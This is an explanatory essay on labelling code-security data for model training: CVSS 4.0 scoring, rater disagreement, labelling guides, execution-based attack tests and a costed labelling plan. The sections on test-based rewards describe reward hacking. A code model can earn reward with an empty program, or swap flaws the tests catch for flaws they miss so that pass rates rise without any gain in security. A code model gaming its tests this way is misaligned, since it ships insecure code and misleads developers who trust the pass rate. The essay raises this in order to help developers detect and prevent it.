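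FIRST based CVSS 4.0 scores on expert comparisons. According to its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), the scoring questions have about 15 million possible sets of answers, including the questions about threats and the user's own systems. FIRST sorted these sets into 270 groups and asked experts which of two groups was more severe. It then ranked the groups with Elo, the chess rating system, counting each comparison as a win for the group the experts judged more severe.

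In standard Elo, a 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning. Elo is the Bradley–Terry model in different units, so CVSS 4.0 gets its severity ranking in much the same way as a reward model learns from preference pairs. The ranking should also have the same trouble with experts who firmly disagree.

The experts' comparisons ranked the flaws by severity, but a ranking doesn't show where "high" ends and "critical" begins. FIRST asked the group's more than 30 members to mark the boundaries between the bands. Five did, and FIRST used the average of their choices.

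CVSS 4.0 also replaces some of the questions that caused trouble. According to Qualys' *CVSSv4 Public Preview Announcement* (2023), FIRST retired Scope because unclear usage led product providers to score inconsistently. Raters now answer the three questions about harm twice, once for the vulnerable system and once for any other systems the attack affects. They no longer have to judge separately whether the attack crosses a boundary.

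User Interaction now has three answers: "none", "passive" and "active". The survey's participants were split on stored cross-site scripting where someone opens the affected page while browsing as usual, which seems to fit "passive". Attack Complexity is now two questions, one about the defences the attacker has to get past and one about the conditions that have to hold, such as two operations happening at just the right moment.

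No published study appears to have tested whether these changes make raters agree more under 4.0 than under 3.1. The extra answer options give raters new things to disagree about, such as whether a click is passive or active. Monen and Chisan (2025) reported in *Ask Not Whether CVSSv3.1 and v4 Scores are Inconsistent* that 4.0 had brought new variation in scores, but their talk was mainly about differences between the two versions rather than between raters.

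### What a labelling guide should specify

Experts often disagree because they have filled in missing facts differently. A labelling guide can supply those facts. For the image parser, it might contain rules like these:

| What to specify | Example |
|---|---|
| Threat model | The attacker can upload any picture but has no account on the server |
| Deployment | The parser runs on a public server that makes thumbnails, and a crash stops the service for everyone |
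| Code in view | Raters read the parser and every function that calls it, and assume that outside libraries work as documented |
| Missing protections | A missing length check counts as a vulnerability only if no caller performs the check |

The deployment matters most for code that people use in many different ways. Stenberg argues in *CVSS is dead to us* (2025) that CVSS is designed for people who know exactly how a product is used, and works less well for curl, which has more than twenty billion installations. A developer who labels code from such a project can pick one or more typical uses and ask for a separate label for each. Similarly, FIRST now explicitly allows several scores for one flaw if it affects several versions or platforms.

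Rules about which code counts as vulnerable can prevent contradictory labels. Zhang and Chen compared the functions in BigVul, DiverseVul and PrimeVul after removing comments and differences in spacing. Of the 25,807 distinct functions that at least one dataset labels as vulnerable, 2,707 (10%) are also labeled "not vulnerable" somewhere in the three datasets. Training a model on all three would therefore give it the same text with opposite labels. Some of those labels are mistakes, but in other cases both labels could be right if the surrounding code differs.

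Raters need a rule for missing protections because the harm they cause is hard to judge. In the CVSS survey, raters agreed least about a router that omits a protective setting on its login cookies. The omission does no harm by itself, but it makes another attack easier. A labeling guide could require raters to ignore such omissions or give them a separate label, such as "weakness, no known attack". Either rule would produce more consistent labels than leaving each rater to decide.

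The evidence that guides raise agreement among security experts is mostly indirect. In the survey by Wunder and colleagues, people who consulted FIRST's documents while scoring did somewhat better on the disputed questions, but they may have been more careful to begin with. CERT/CC improved its instructions after its analysts disagreed, but didn't repeat the test.

*The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* identifies eight recurring causes of conflicting CVSS scores, based on discussions with the NVD, six other organisations that issue scores, and members of FIRST's group. The group is now adding explanations of scoring differences to its FAQ. Scores from the NVD and the issuers have diverged less since 2025, but other reporting practices changed at about the same time, so clearer rules may not be the reason. Some of the differences were correct, and a guide shouldn't remove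 those.

A developer can test a labeling guide in two rounds. First, two experts label some programs without it, discuss why they disagreed, and help revise the rules. Then two other experts label a new set of programs with the revised guide. The programs should be new because people who have just discussed a program will agree about it regardless of the guide. Detecting a rise in agreement from 66% to 80% would take about 150 programs in each round.

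Higher agreement doesn't always mean better labels. If a guide told experts to call every copy without a length check vulnerable, they would agree almost perfectly but mislabel every function whose callers already check the length. Letting raters answer "can't tell from this code" may lower agreement a little, but it shows the developer where to provide more context.

### Running the code

For many flaws, the developer can run an attack against the program and record what happens, and an observed failure leaves less to argue about.

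Memory errors are the easiest to catch. An overflow may have no visible effect, because the extra bytes may land in memory the program isn't using, but a memory-error detector can expose it. When a program is compiled with AddressSanitizer, for instance, the compiler leaves a forbidden strip on each side of every buffer and adds a check before each memory access. If the image parser copies a 4,000-byte caption into its 256-byte buffer, the copy runs into the forbidden strip, and the detector stops the program and prints the line responsible. Similar tools catch the use of memory that was never filled in and errors that depend on timing.

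An attack test needs an input and a rule for deciding whether the attack worked. For an overflow, the detector's report is enough to decide. To test for SQL injection, a tester might enter a database command into a search box and check whether the page lists records that should be hidden.

When a test finds nothing, it helps to know how far the input got. Zhang and Chen's agent checks, in order, whether the program reached the suspected function, whether it ran the suspected line, and whether anything went wrong. If the program never reached the function, the agent tries a different route to it. If the program ran the line with no visible error, the agent may need another way to detect the damage.

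If a repaired version exists, the developer can replay the same attack on it. Everything except the source code should stay the same, including the input, the machine and the detector's settings. Zhang and Chen also check that the two compiled programs differ, since otherwise the replay would test the same program twice. If the attack works on the old version and fails on the new one, the developer gets a label for the old version and a preference pair with the new version marked as better. The failed attack doesn't show that the repair is complete.

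When a failed attack is the only evidence about an item, the developer should label the item "undecided", as in Zhang and Chen's audit, and either leave it out of training or send it to an expert. Labelling such items safe would teach the model that hard-to-trigger flaws are harmless.

The same tests can serve as a reward. The code model writes a program, the developer's system runs it, and the program earns a point if it does its job and every attack fails. Without the ordinary tests, which check that the program does its job, an empty program would earn the point because it resists all attacks. Wu and colleagues had about 24,000 coding tasks and found it too expensive to write ordinary tests for them, so they rewarded programs whose length and structure stayed close to what the model had written before training. A program between 30% shorter and 50% longer than the original got the full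 reward for length. This avoids the expense of writing tests, but a program of the right length can still do the wrong thing.

Many training snippets are single functions that can't run without the rest of their project. Even when the code runs, training can require thousands of tests at every step. Execution is therefore more practical for labelling a fixed dataset, or for training on small self-contained programs, than for training on pieces of large projects.

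### What a passed test misses

Passing a test shows only that the attacks in the test didn't work. Suppose 30 of every 100 programs that a model writes are insecure, and the tests catch 24 of those. Then 76 programs pass, and 70 of them, or 92%, are secure, so the results are useful information about the model as it stands.

Training against the tests can make the pass rate a much less useful measure of security. The model is rewarded for avoiding the flaws that the tests catch, and it may replace them with flaws that the tests miss. If 30 of its 100 programs are still insecure but the tests now catch only 6 of them instead of 24, the pass rate rises from 76% to 94% with no improvement in security. With the image parser, the model could learn to write code that rejects a length of 4,000 but still accepts −1. The same problem occurs when a patch stops the supplied exploit but leaves the flaw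 in place.

The developer can reduce this risk by generating new attack inputs for every test, so that the model can't learn a fixed list. The developer can also keep some kinds of attack out of training and use them only to check the result. If the pass rate rises on the attacks used in training but not on the others, the model has probably learned the tests.

Some flaws don't look like failures. Suppose a photo website gives each private album a number, and a user can open a stranger's album by changing the number in the web address. The program doesn't crash or trigger a memory-error detector. It displays the album just as it would for the owner. No tool can tell from the program's behaviour alone that this user wasn't supposed to see it.

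Somebody has to write down what is allowed, for instance "only the owner, and people the owner has invited, may open a private album". A simple test can then log in as a stranger, request the album and check that access is refused. Testing for flaws in a program's logic, such as letting customers use a discount code twice, requires the same kind of written rule.

A mistake in the statement affects every label that depends on it. If the writer forgets that moderators may open reported albums, the test will mark every program that lets them do so as insecure, and the model will learn to lock moderators out. These errors all go in the same direction, so repetition can't average them out. Having a second expert review each statement is worthwhile because an hour of review may prevent thousands of wrong labels.

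### Work that still needs experts

Writing these statements is probably the best use of an expert's time, because one statement can determine the labels for any number of programs. Experts who disagree about a statement also find out before anyone has labelled anything.

Experts should also audit a random sample of the labels that the tests produce. If an expert checks 150 labels and finds no mistakes, the true error rate is probably below 2%. The expert should judge each program before seeing the test's verdict, just as a security firm should rate a flaw before seeing Claude's rating. Programs that passed deserve especially close attention, because a missed flaw, unlike a successful attack, leaves no evidence that anyone can replay.

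Running the code can't settle how much harm a flaw does. A test can show that a picture crashes the thumbnail server and how long the server takes to restart. But experts, or the people who will use the system, have to decide whether an hour without thumbnails is worse than one leaked photo, because that depends on what people value.

### A labelling plan for 1,000 items

Suppose a developer needs to label 600 functions from old security fixes as vulnerable or not, pick the safer program in each of 200 pairs where attacks haven't shown which one it is, and rate 200 flaws for severity.

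An AI agent tries to attack all 600 functions. Zhang and Chen's agent settled 76% of its functions, so the plan is based on the agent settling 450 here and leaving 150 for the experts. At their cost of about $1.70 per function, this step costs around $1,000.

Two experts read each undecided function separately, and a third reads the functions they disagree on. The plan takes its time and disagreement figures for this step from Risse and colleagues' audit, in which two researchers spent a combined total of at least half an hour per function and disagreed on 18%. Two experts also judge each pair of programs, at nine minutes per judgement, and a third judges the pairs they disagree on. The plan assumes they disagree 34% of the time, as the two engineers who labelled Python programs did.

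Three experts rate each flaw's severity in a specified setting, because raters have disagreed most about severity and no test can help resolve it. The plan allows five minutes per rating. Allodi and colleagues gave their participants about three, but they didn't have to read a description of the setting.

| Task | Items | Who labels them | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions the agent settles | 450 | Agent, with one expert auditing 150 of them | 38 |
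| Functions the agent leaves undecided | 150 | Two experts, and a third if they differ | 82 |
| Pairs of programs | 200 | Two experts, and a third if they differ | 70 |
| Severity ratings | 200 | Three experts | 50 |
| Writing and trying out the guide | – | Two experts | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 280 |

The 40 hours for the guide are a guess, and pay for only a small trial. The audit allows 15 minutes per function.

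If experts read all 600 functions under the same rules, it would take them about 327 hours instead of 120. Most of that saving depends on how many functions the agent can settle. Zhang and Chen's agent could study the fix to find the flaw and replay its attacks on the repaired version. Neither is possible with code a model has just written. If the agent settled only 200 of the 600 functions, the saving would shrink from about 207 hours to 71. That would still be worth $1,000 if an expert's time costs more than about $14 an hour.

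The time needed to label the pairs is less certain. The figure of nine minutes per pair comes from general developers, who called most of the security pairs equal. Specialists who trace how an attacker's input reaches the code might need 15 minutes per pair, which would raise the total from 70 hours to about 117. They should also be allowed to answer "equally safe".
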